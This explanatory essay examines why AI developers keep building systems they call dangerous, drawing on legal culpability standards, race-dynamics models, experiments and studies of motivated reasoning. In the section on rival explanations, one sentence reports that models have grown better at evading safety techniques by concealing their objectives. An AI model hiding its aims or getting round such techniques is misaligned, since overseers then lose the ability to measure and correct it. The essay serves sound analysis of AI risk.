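# Why AI developers build systems they recognise as dangerous: motivated reasoning and race dynamics

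## Failing to foresee a harm and foreseeing it but going ahead

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability so far. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the heads of all three have said publicly that the technology could end in catastrophe. On 30 May 2023 their chief executives, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, Amodei put the chance that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%" (Fortune, 2023). When an interviewer asked him on 17 September 2025 for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). In the prospectus for its first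 sale of shares, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). All three companies kept releasing more capable models throughout this period.

Investigators of technological disasters usually try to learn why nobody foresaw the harm. The people in charge of AI say they do foresee harm, or a fair chance of it, so the question is why they continue. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh described them as fearing a race they are trying to win. There are several possible explanations, some more creditable to the developers than others, and choosing among them requires more precise terms for what a person knew than everyday speech provides.

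### Grades of knowledge

Criminal lawyers have such a vocabulary. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US state legislatures, contains four grades of culpability. Applied to the result of an act, they run as follows:

- A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is his conscious object.
- He acts *knowingly* when he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not he wants it.
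- He acts *recklessly* when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation.
- He acts *negligently* when he should have been aware of such a risk and was not, and the failure departs grossly from the care that a reasonable person would take.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk, and from knowledge in that he is not practically certain the harm will occur. An executive who puts the chance of disaster at 25% is aware of the risk but far from certain of the harm, so whether he is reckless depends on whether taking the risk is justified. A surgeon who operates on a patient with a one in four chance of dying during the operation is not considered reckless if the patient agreed and would otherwise have died. Much of the dispute about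 AI developers is over whether they have a comparable justification.

In the ordinary sense, "proceeding knowingly" requires less than it does under the Code. It means going ahead with an act while believing that it carries a serious risk of grave harm. An executive who states such a risk and carries on fits this description without any legal finding.

The Code's four grades sort people by the belief that accompanied the act. Antill explains in *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* that many philosophers instead judge blame by how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. Two executives might both put the risk at 25%. If one would halt after a bad test result and the other would find grounds to discount it, the Code could put them in the same grade, although most people would think worse of the second.

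Wilful blindness is a further category, in which a person avoids information because he suspects it would show that he ought to stop. The US Supreme Court set out its limits in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied nearly all of a French company's fryer, working from one sold abroad that bore no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could lawfully sell the product but did not tell him about the copying, and he found no patent. The Court held that a wilfully blind person must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Indifference to a known risk was not enough, so wilful blindness is more culpable than recklessness and close to actual knowledge.

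An AI company would meet that description if it strongly suspected that a model had a dangerous ability and for that reason declined to run the test that would show whether it did. The company's public warnings about extinction would not rebut the charge of blindness, because they concern the technology in general rather than the model it chose not to test.

### An unforeseen harm, a concealed harm, and AI

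Around 1930, chemists at General Motors introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the older ones were poisonous or flammable. In 1974, more than forty years later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. It is hard to call the inventors even negligent, since nothing available to them would have alerted a reasonable person to the danger.

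The tobacco companies, by contrast, foresaw the harm and went ahead. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), a civil racketeering case, the federal judge Gladys Kessler traced a conspiracy back to 1953, when the companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and devised a public relations plan to counter health concerns about smoking. According to CNNMoney (2006), she found that they kept denying the effects of smoking, "which they recognized internally decades ago", after the Surgeon General's 1964 report had linked it to lung cancer. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her as saying that they also suppressed research and destroyed documents. But she held that one of the government's accusations was unproven, namely that the companies had intentionally kept safer cigarettes off the market. In 2009, according to vLex, an appeals court affirmed her ruling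 in part and vacated it in part. No manufacturer could have known which smokers would die, but among millions of customers some deaths were practically certain, so the companies arguably acted with knowledge in the Code's sense and not merely recklessly.

AI differs from both cases. People have predicted the harm for decades, and the developers' chief executives signed a public statement about it, so nobody can claim not to have foreseen it. The companies also have not hidden the general danger as the tobacco companies did, although a company can speak freely about extinction and still say little about what its latest model did in testing.

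The risk is also far more uncertain than that of smoking. Experts have reached no consensus on how likely a catastrophe is, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* listed stated probabilities of 0.1%, 10% and 100%, then asked how anyone could calculate one. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects disaster if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods, said the median estimate in a survey of AI researchers was something like 10%. The interviewer asked Amodei about the destruction of humanity, but his figure was for things going badly, which could include many other outcomes.

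Finally, the people taking the risk would suffer from it too. A tobacco executive could decline to smoke, but nobody who runs an AI company could similarly avoid a catastrophe that affects everyone. Some of them seem to have considered this. Axios reported that in July 2025, after his company released Grok-4, Elon Musk said that even if AI was not going to be good, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in November 2026 that the chance was "maybe 20 percent" that within a year AI acting against its makers' intentions would leave them dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asked why a man who believed this would keep his seat. Their exposure rules out the simplest selfish explanation, that the company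 profits while only its customers are harmed. It does not rule out selfishness altogether, because the gains go first to shareholders and staff, and most of the people at risk had no part in the decision. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

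### Rival explanations

A psychologist writing in Down To Earth attributes three reasons to the developers: the benefits of AI, the need to build a dangerous system to learn how to control it, and the race with others. Critics add two less flattering explanations. More than one of these explanations may apply to the same company, or to the same person at different times.

Developers may judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. This was Amodei's view in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. The benefits Anthropic described to investors include leaps in curing diseases and higher productivity in every sector, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. With a 25% chance of a bad outcome, the expected value is positive only if the benefit of the good outcome is more than a third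 as large as the harm of the bad one. But the alternative to building now is often building later, so a developer who reasons this way should be able to say what would be lost by waiting and how much risk waiting would remove. Such a calculation, made before the decision, would be evidence for this explanation, and so would a record of plans that changed when the estimate of risk changed.

Others hold that nobody can make a dangerous system safe without having one to work on. Down To Earth compares such a system to a spacecraft, which engineers can study from afar but cannot really test without going to space. OpenAI's "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing each model and learning from its faults, follows the same reasoning. A developer with this motive should build no further than its safety experiments require, and each generation of models should leave it better able to tell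 whether the next is safe. Anthropic's prospectus gives reason to doubt the second of these. Nolan reports that the company's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic says its ability to measure whether they are aligned with human intentions "may decline as a result".

The replaceability argument is the claim that abstaining changes nothing because someone else would do the same thing. AI developers usually add that someone else would do it worse. The argument is persuasive because of race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to trade safety for speed because the others may do so. Someone who sincerely believes it has reason to press for a halt that binds everyone, and to stop when rivals stop. Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, but Umoh notes that the limits he proposed depend on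 coordination across the industry. One would expect this proposal from someone who sincerely believes the argument, but also from a company that wanted credit for proposing a halt and did not think it would ever have to observe one. Distinguishing the two requires knowing whether a worse rival exists and how close it is, and then seeing what the company does when the others agree to stop.

Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence to reach the conclusion they want while believing they are impartial. Psychologists have produced the effect in experiments. Because AI developers say their product is not harmless, the suspect belief is more often about themselves, for instance that they are more careful than their competitors or that they would stop if the danger became too great. They have a lot to gain from believing this. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists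 93 pages of risks* put Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion. The explanation gains support if the same people demand stronger proof of bad news than of good news, or if their opinions change when their financial stakes change.

The last possibility is that the warnings are insincere and meant to advertise the product's power or to steer regulators. The Los Angeles Times (2023) took up this suspicion on the day the extinction statement appeared. Internal papers showing that executives dismissed the danger would be strong evidence for it, and papers showing that they worried more than they said in public would be evidence against it. The State of AI proposed an easier test, which was whether Anthropic would repeat the warning in its share prospectus. Talk of extinction had had few consequences for the company, but officers and directors sign a prospectus. The warning did appear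 there, which is only modest evidence of sincerity because companies going public commonly list every hazard they can think of. A sceptic about the marketing theory could add that, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the filing mentions existential risk only briefly.

### Why motivated reasoning is hard to prove

Motivated reasoning is much easier to allege than to prove, because a belief can suit its holder and still be true. A pharmacist profits from the belief that medicines help people, and that belief is correct. Similarly, a founder's shares may explain why he likes the replaceability argument, but showing that the argument is flawed requires examining the argument itself.

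Beliefs can also match self-interest without motivated reasoning. People who think AI is worth building apply for jobs at AI companies, most people who think it monstrous do not, and some employees who change their minds leave. The remaining staff would be largely persuaded of the company's case even if every one of them had reasoned impeccably.

Bias is also hard to identify here because it is a departure from a sound estimate, and there is no agreed estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe. Kessler could compare what the tobacco companies wrote in private with what they told the public. An outsider who hears one executive put the risk at 5% and another at 50% has no similar way to tell which estimate, if either, is biased by self-interest.

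The other side is open to the same charge of motivated reasoning. Yann LeCun, who considers the fear of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger, was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, which had its own models to promote. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement when the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Scher's institute would lose much of its purpose if superintelligence proved easy to control. Writers concerned with data centres and AI weapons, such as Lennard (2026) in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, have some reason to hope that the larger danger is a fantasy, because it competes with those issues for attention. These people cannot all be right about the risk, but knowing what each would like to be true does not help anyone decide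 who is.

### Five questions

What people did and wrote at the time is better evidence than their interests. Five questions help to find this evidence, in AI cases and others.

- What did the people deciding know, and when did they know it? The answer separates those who failed to notice a danger from those who saw it, and both from those who took care not to look.
- What reason did they give? It matters whom they gave it to, and whether they gave it before the decision or only afterwards. A reason that changes each time events remove the previous one was probably not what moved them.
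- Was the rival or the deadline real? People can sincerely believe in a competitor who does not exist. Where they did, one should ask what they had done to find out, and whether they kept going once they learned the truth.
- What became of dissent? An organisation that wants to know whether it is wrong has a use for colleagues who object. If managers sidelined the objectors without answering them, that suggests that the conclusion came first.
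- What slowed or stopped the work? It might have been a test result, a law, an accident, a shortage of money or an agreement with competitors. If managers had promised to stop when a particular danger appeared, and it appeared, their conduct at that point is better evidence of what they believed than the promise was.

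## A model and an experiment in which competitors take risks they understand

A race between developers can end in disaster even if they all judge the danger correctly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team knows how likely its own carelessness is to cause a disaster and weighs that against the value of winning. None of the teams is in denial, unlike the people in the economist Roland Bénabou's model of groups that ignore bad news together. If such teams still cut safety, then an AI company's decision to keep building while warning of catastrophe is not enough to show motivated reasoning.

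### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a number drawn at random from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winning AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

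The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities vary widely, and a team gains little advantage by giving up safety.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe and successful AI no better than a disaster.

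Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought that this was close to the real state of AI research at the time, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams are then in the same position, and one can look for an equilibrium, a safety level such that if everyone else has chosen it, no team gains by choosing differently. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

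- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to it, because its AI works with probability s, while a rival's win is worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work by ε. This costs it ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n and s = μ/(ne), which is also the paper's formula. If this is more than 1, the teams choose s = 1.

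When μ = 1, two teams with e = 1 choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. For two teams with e = 0.4 and the same μ, the formula gives 1.25, so both take complete precautions and no disaster occurs.

The two teams with e = 1 would both do better if they kept to complete safety (s = 1). Each would still win half the time, but every win would be safe, so each team's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. But if one team stays at s = 1 and the other drops to 0.8, the second wins 68% of the time, and its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 54%. The first team has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until s reaches 0.5, where a further cut would lower a team's chance of winning safely.

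At this equilibrium every team is equally careful, so none can claim that a rival would be more dangerous. They cut safety only because each would rather win than see another team win. A race can therefore occur without the version of the replaceability argument that AI developers use, in which the rival would do worse, although that argument would give a team another reason to dislike a rival's victory. Teams could also misjudge how much they should dislike it. If two teams whose enmity should be 0.4 persuade themselves that it is 1, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%, even though they make no mistake about the technology.

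*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a military example of the same reasoning. Leaders might accept a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons, and with it human extinction, if they thought that holding back meant a 99% chance of losing a war. If the weapons would prevent defeat, this trade is rational for anyone who thinks defeat is more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. It may still be reckless in the legal sense, which depends on whether the risk is justifiable. The Armstrong model likewise includes only the teams' payoffs, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

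### What the teams know about each other

One might expect teams to be more careful once they know where they stand. In the model they are less careful.

In the first case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others'. It then chooses a safety level of s = x/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, and cutting safety raises its chance of winning by a larger proportion than it would for a stronger team.

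If every team knows every capability, only the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best matters. To draw level with a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and winning at that level is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the second team would do better by overtaking, so the leader takes precautions only up to that level. The leader's safety therefore increases with its lead, from almost none when it is barely ahead to complete safety when it is far ahead.

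With μ = 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Ignorance makes the largest difference when enmity is low. Two fairly friendly teams run no risk of disaster if they know neither team's capabilities, but the risk rises to more than a third once they can see how close they are. More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and μ is high, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to beat a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that rivals build trust or merge.

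### The 2026 race experiment

Real people might not behave like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to race each other in pairs in a game. The game was developed from a theoretical model that Han helped develop in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, competitors need a certain number of rounds of development to reach AI supremacy.

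Each player played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. A player also earned 1 unit for the round if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20% chance of ending each time. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

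The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser could not suffer a setback.

For example, in a game of nine rounds (the expected length) with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins outright, faces a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. If both always choose Unsafe, they tie again, but each faces a 90% risk and can expect about 7 units.

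Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and 340 of them finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. On average, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The experimenters had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. Players' taste for risk, measured by a separate choice among six gambles, did not predict their play either. The experimenters added the 10% group after seeing the results of the other two. It differed from each of them by about a third of a standard deviation, which was only just statistically significant.

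After their main predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe) about 2.4 times as high. In a fuller analysis, the ratio was 1.8 to 1.9 for players whose own last move had been Safe. In another analysis, planned in advance, that gave each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent reaction to the rival's last move may therefore reflect pairs that had settled into Unsafe play early. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

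The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. This result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the coefficients have the opposite sign, with those in the lead slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that careful players take risks when they fall behind, but not that all players do.

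Some players were likely making a mistake. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a simplified version of the game in which players could use only four fixed strategies. With the maximum risk at 90%, the only equilibrium in this version was for everyone to start with Safe and then copy their rival's previous move. Against a rival who does this, an Unsafe move usually gains a lead for only one round. Yet real players at that setting chose Unsafe more than half the time.

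The experiment provides only limited evidence about companies. Every player had a rival and the prize for winning never changed, so the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The players were anonymous strangers competing for £2, with no regulators, employees or reputations to consider. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt the losers and people outside the race. The experiment does supplement the model with some evidence that risk-taking can spread among competitors who have no particular taste for risk.

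### Why rivals doubt a true warning

A developer who finds evidence of danger could share it, and if the others believed it, they might all slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two labs in this position. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

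A lab benefits when its rival slows down, so it has a reason to issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, and the rival knows this. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous, and a competitor then announces that it is. If the competitor would announce this every time it was true and half the time when it was false, the lab should raise its estimate to only 33%. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper.) An honest competitor is no more believable than a manipulative one, because their announcements look the same. If a lab selects its most alarming evidence to make a true warning more persuasive, rivals learn to distrust whatever it shares.

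This also affects how a lab responds to its own evidence. A lab that undertakes a safety project falls behind unless its rival does too, and it cannot count on the rival to believe its warning. It therefore acts only when the risk is so great that acting would be worthwhile even if it fell behind. The rival does the same, so the two labs may carry on at a level of risk at which both would have preferred to act together. The author calls this a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay in its earlier state after conditions have changed.

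In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, presumably because the rival would soon catch a false one. But closely matched teams that know each other's capabilities also take the greatest risks in the Armstrong model.

A small disaster that everyone could see would not have this credibility problem. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even such a disaster would not slow a winner-takes-all race unless it also changed the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to make developers liable for harm. It could speed the race up, because if each competitor believes that its own AI is more likely to turn out well than its rival's, then the worse the possible catastrophe, the more important it seems to get there first.

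### Objections to race models

In the Armstrong model, safety only slows a team down. A commenter in the *ai arms race* discussions on the forum LessWrong objected that developers need some safety to make a system effective in the real world. This is true of a good deal of safety work, since customers will not pay for a product that ignores their instructions. But developers would do that work anyway, and the model concerns the precautions that remain after it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states the underlying assumption plainly: developing general AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. If that were wrong and skipping precautions gained a developer very little, μ would be high and the model would give a safe result. Two teams with e = 1 take complete precautions once μ reaches 2. The objection is therefore about the size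 of μ in AI development, which the model leaves open.

Another objection is that the original model assumes the most capable team always wins and only its precautions matter. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager built a version without these assumptions, partly because leading AI labs had published their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, which the original model would not predict. Their version allows for luck, so a small lead might only slightly improve a team's chance of winning. When luck matters a lot, the race is perfectly safe whatever the teams know. As luck matters less, the danger grows, and at first it is greatest when teams know only their own capabilities. It becomes greatest when teams also know one another's capabilities only once small leads are nearly decisive. The finding that knowledge is harmful therefore applies to a narrower set of races than Armstrong and colleagues'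 paper suggests.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also changed the model so that the losers' carelessness can cause a disaster too, and this increases the danger. Weaker teams then have more reason to be careful, but each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and is tempted to leave safety to the others. The second effect is stronger. The researchers warned against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

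Companies can also sell AI side by side, so there may be no single winner, but the problem remains. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership. Each gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. With illustrative figures, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, whereas a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. The labs would slow to the same pace without a rule if each published its findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. This is consistent with the Armstrong result, because knowing how capable a rival is differs from having the rival's findings. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, and in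 the model it does not slow the race.

The most serious objection is that the teams choose once and the payoffs never change, whereas real companies watch each other for years and can respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and both firms lose everything if it happens.

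Early on, profits grow fast enough to outweigh the danger, so each firm continues whatever the other does. Later the danger outweighs the extra profit, and each firm would like to stop if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the start of this later stage, because a firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on alone.

If the news travels slowly enough, however, both firms may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. The delay matters for AI because outsiders often do not see a company's most capable models until it releases them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes such a delay in its own model of competing AI firms.

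Doubt about the rival has a similar effect to delay. Suppose each firm thinks the other may never stop, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust they almost certainly stop. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that avoiding death therefore depends on being able to trust other firms. Better monitoring does not always help. A firm that can quickly detect when its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and stop second, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

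Whether developers are in a race of this kind depends partly on what they believe about the costs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this point to states and describes them as facing a problem of trust, because each would be better off if both held back than if they raced. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which also concerns states, the outcome depends on how bad each side thinks a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two are in the race. If the fear of catastrophe is great enough, the leader pauses even though its rival continues, because the leader will probably win anyway. If the same holds for companies, a company that believes it is well ahead and describes the danger as extreme has a reason to pause alone. If it does not pause, it may be less sure of its lead than it claims, or it may think catastrophe less likely or less bad than its warnings suggest.

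## Experiments on how people come to believe what suits them

In the race models, competitors cut safety even when they judge the danger correctly. Real people often misjudge a question when they have a stake in the answer. Experiments by psychologists and economists can show how this bias arises and how strong it tends to be. The subjects were mostly students, competitive debaters and online volunteers rather than AI developers, so the experiments can't show whether a particular executive is biased.

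### Why people cannot believe whatever they like

The standard account of the mechanism comes from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguished people who want an accurate answer from people who want a particular one. People who want an accurate answer use whatever methods of reasoning they think best, while those who want a particular answer use the methods most likely to produce it. But people in the second group cannot believe the answer merely because they want to. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

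The bias affects how people build a case for what they want to believe. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may work out a theory of why her personality suits her to study. She feels objective because she does not notice that she could also argue the opposite from her own memories.

Motivated reasoning is therefore easiest where the evidence is ambiguous. An engineer may persuade himself that a hairline crack in a bridge is harmless, but not that a collapsed bridge is standing. The evidence about AI catastrophe is similarly ambiguous. Nobody has seen such a catastrophe, and estimates of its probability differ so widely that a developer can find a respectable argument for almost any figure.

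A desire to be accurate reduces bias only to a limited extent. In some of the experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less swayed by first impressions, but only if the experimenter warned them before they saw the evidence. A later warning had no effect, apparently because the bias had already shaped how they interpreted the evidence. If the same is true in AI companies, executives who know in advance that they must defend their interpretation of a safety test to outsiders will interpret it more carefully than those who find out afterwards.

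Critics in the 1970s pointed out that such results had another explanation. Someone who takes credit for a success may simply find that explanation more plausible, given what he already believes about himself. Self-selection among AI staff raises the same problem. Later experimenters avoided this problem by randomly assigning people a stake in one side, so that those on opposite sides began with similar beliefs.

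### Coming to believe one's own side

In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had 94 people negotiate a fictitious lawsuit in pairs, with one person on each side. Participants read the case materials, said what settlement would be fair and predicted what the judge would award, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy. Some learned which side they were on before reading the materials, and the others learned only afterwards.

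*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) compares laboratory studies, including an experiment on legal settlements. In pairs who knew their roles before reading the case, the two sides' ideas of a fair settlement were about $26,000 further apart than in other pairs, and their predictions of the judge's award were about $25,500 further apart. Both effects were around one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. When other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, the effects were about half as big.

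People who learned their role only after reading the materials had the same incentive to favour their own side, but it affected their judgment much less. This fits Kunda's account, in which the bias acts on how people gather and interpret evidence. It also means that both sides in a dispute can sincerely think they are asking only for what is fair, and each can see the other's refusal as greed.

Schwardmann and colleagues tested whether skilled people outside the laboratory do the same. They studied 473 debaters and 19 motions at four international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion and give them 15 minutes to prepare. In one debate, teams argued over whether to regret the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Just before the speeches began, the researchers asked debaters how likely certain factual statements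 were to be true. Each statement would help one side if it were true, and the researchers again paid for accuracy.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were 7.2 percentage points apart, with each group more inclined to believe the facts that helped its side. The researchers also asked how likely the proposing side was to win in the other rooms, so that debaters' opinions of their own skill would not affect the answer. Here the gap was 5.9 points. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. On two of the three measures, debaters differed more by randomly assigned side than by political leaning.

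The gaps were about as wide after an hour of debate, although the debaters listed more arguments for the other side than before. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from €5 to €50 made no significant difference. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as biased about which side had the better case. Expert judges at the competitions predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the bias persists among people who know about it.

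Part of the cause was that debaters spent their preparation time looking for arguments for their own side and then didn't allow for how one-sided their search had been. This could happen even to someone with nothing to gain, so an employee whose job is to write the case for releasing a model might come to believe it even if he owned no shares. Believing one's own case may also help in making it. Debaters whose opinions happened to match their assigned side scored higher, and a founder who believes his own pitch may likewise find it easier to raise money.

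Advisers can also persuade themselves even when their own money is at stake. In Chen and Gesche (2017), one of the laboratory studies in the comparison, 99 people played a game of giving financial advice. Those who stood to earn a commission for recommending a particular asset were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. Someone who was only lying to clients would have no reason to choose that asset, which is why economists have also looked at the houses that mortgage bankers bought for themselves before 2008.

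Schwardmann and colleagues cite two studies from outside the laboratory. Huffman and others (2019) found that managers misremembered feedback on their past performance in ways that kept them overconfident. Di Tella and others (2007) studied squatters, some of whom obtained legal title to their land more or less by chance, and found that those who did became more favourable to markets. The managers and squatters had real interests at stake and years to form their opinions, so their situation was closer to that of AI executives than a laboratory subject's is.

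### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a comfortable belief by not asking a question. Dana, Weber and Kuang tested this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007) with a game in which one person chooses between two ways of paying herself and a stranger. Option A pays her $6 and the stranger $1, while option B pays them $5 each. When people could see all the payments, 74% gave up the extra dollar and chose B.

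The experimenters then ran the game with other players and hid the stranger's payments from them. A coin toss had decided whether those payments stayed the same or were swapped between A and B. If they were swapped, A was better for both people. Players could find out by clicking a button, which was free, but 44% chose without doing so. In the games where A was worse for the stranger, only 37% now chose B. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people who had chosen fairly when the payments were visible did so mainly because they disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

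Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room: Illusory preference for fairness? A comment*, removed the possibility that players were merely avoiding an extra click. They made every player open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the stranger's payments. They also kept the choices anonymous, even to the experimenters. They recruited only 54 students, half of them to be the strangers, but the result was similar. The share choosing the fair option fell from 78% to 22%, and 53% of players chose not to see the stranger's payments.

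Later studies found a weaker effect. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 people and found that 40% avoided the information. Altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points, less than half the drop in the original experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviewed 14 studies in which between 16% and 73% of people stayed ignorant. It also describes experiments that found no effect, including some in Norway. Some players may just not have been paying attention.

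In an experiment by Grossman, players were most likely to stay ignorant of the payments when ignorance was the default. Fewer stayed ignorant when they had to choose whether to see the payments, and fewer still when they would see them unless they declined. If this carries over to AI, a rule that a company must test every model before release would do more to prevent such ignorance than a policy of testing when someone asks for it.

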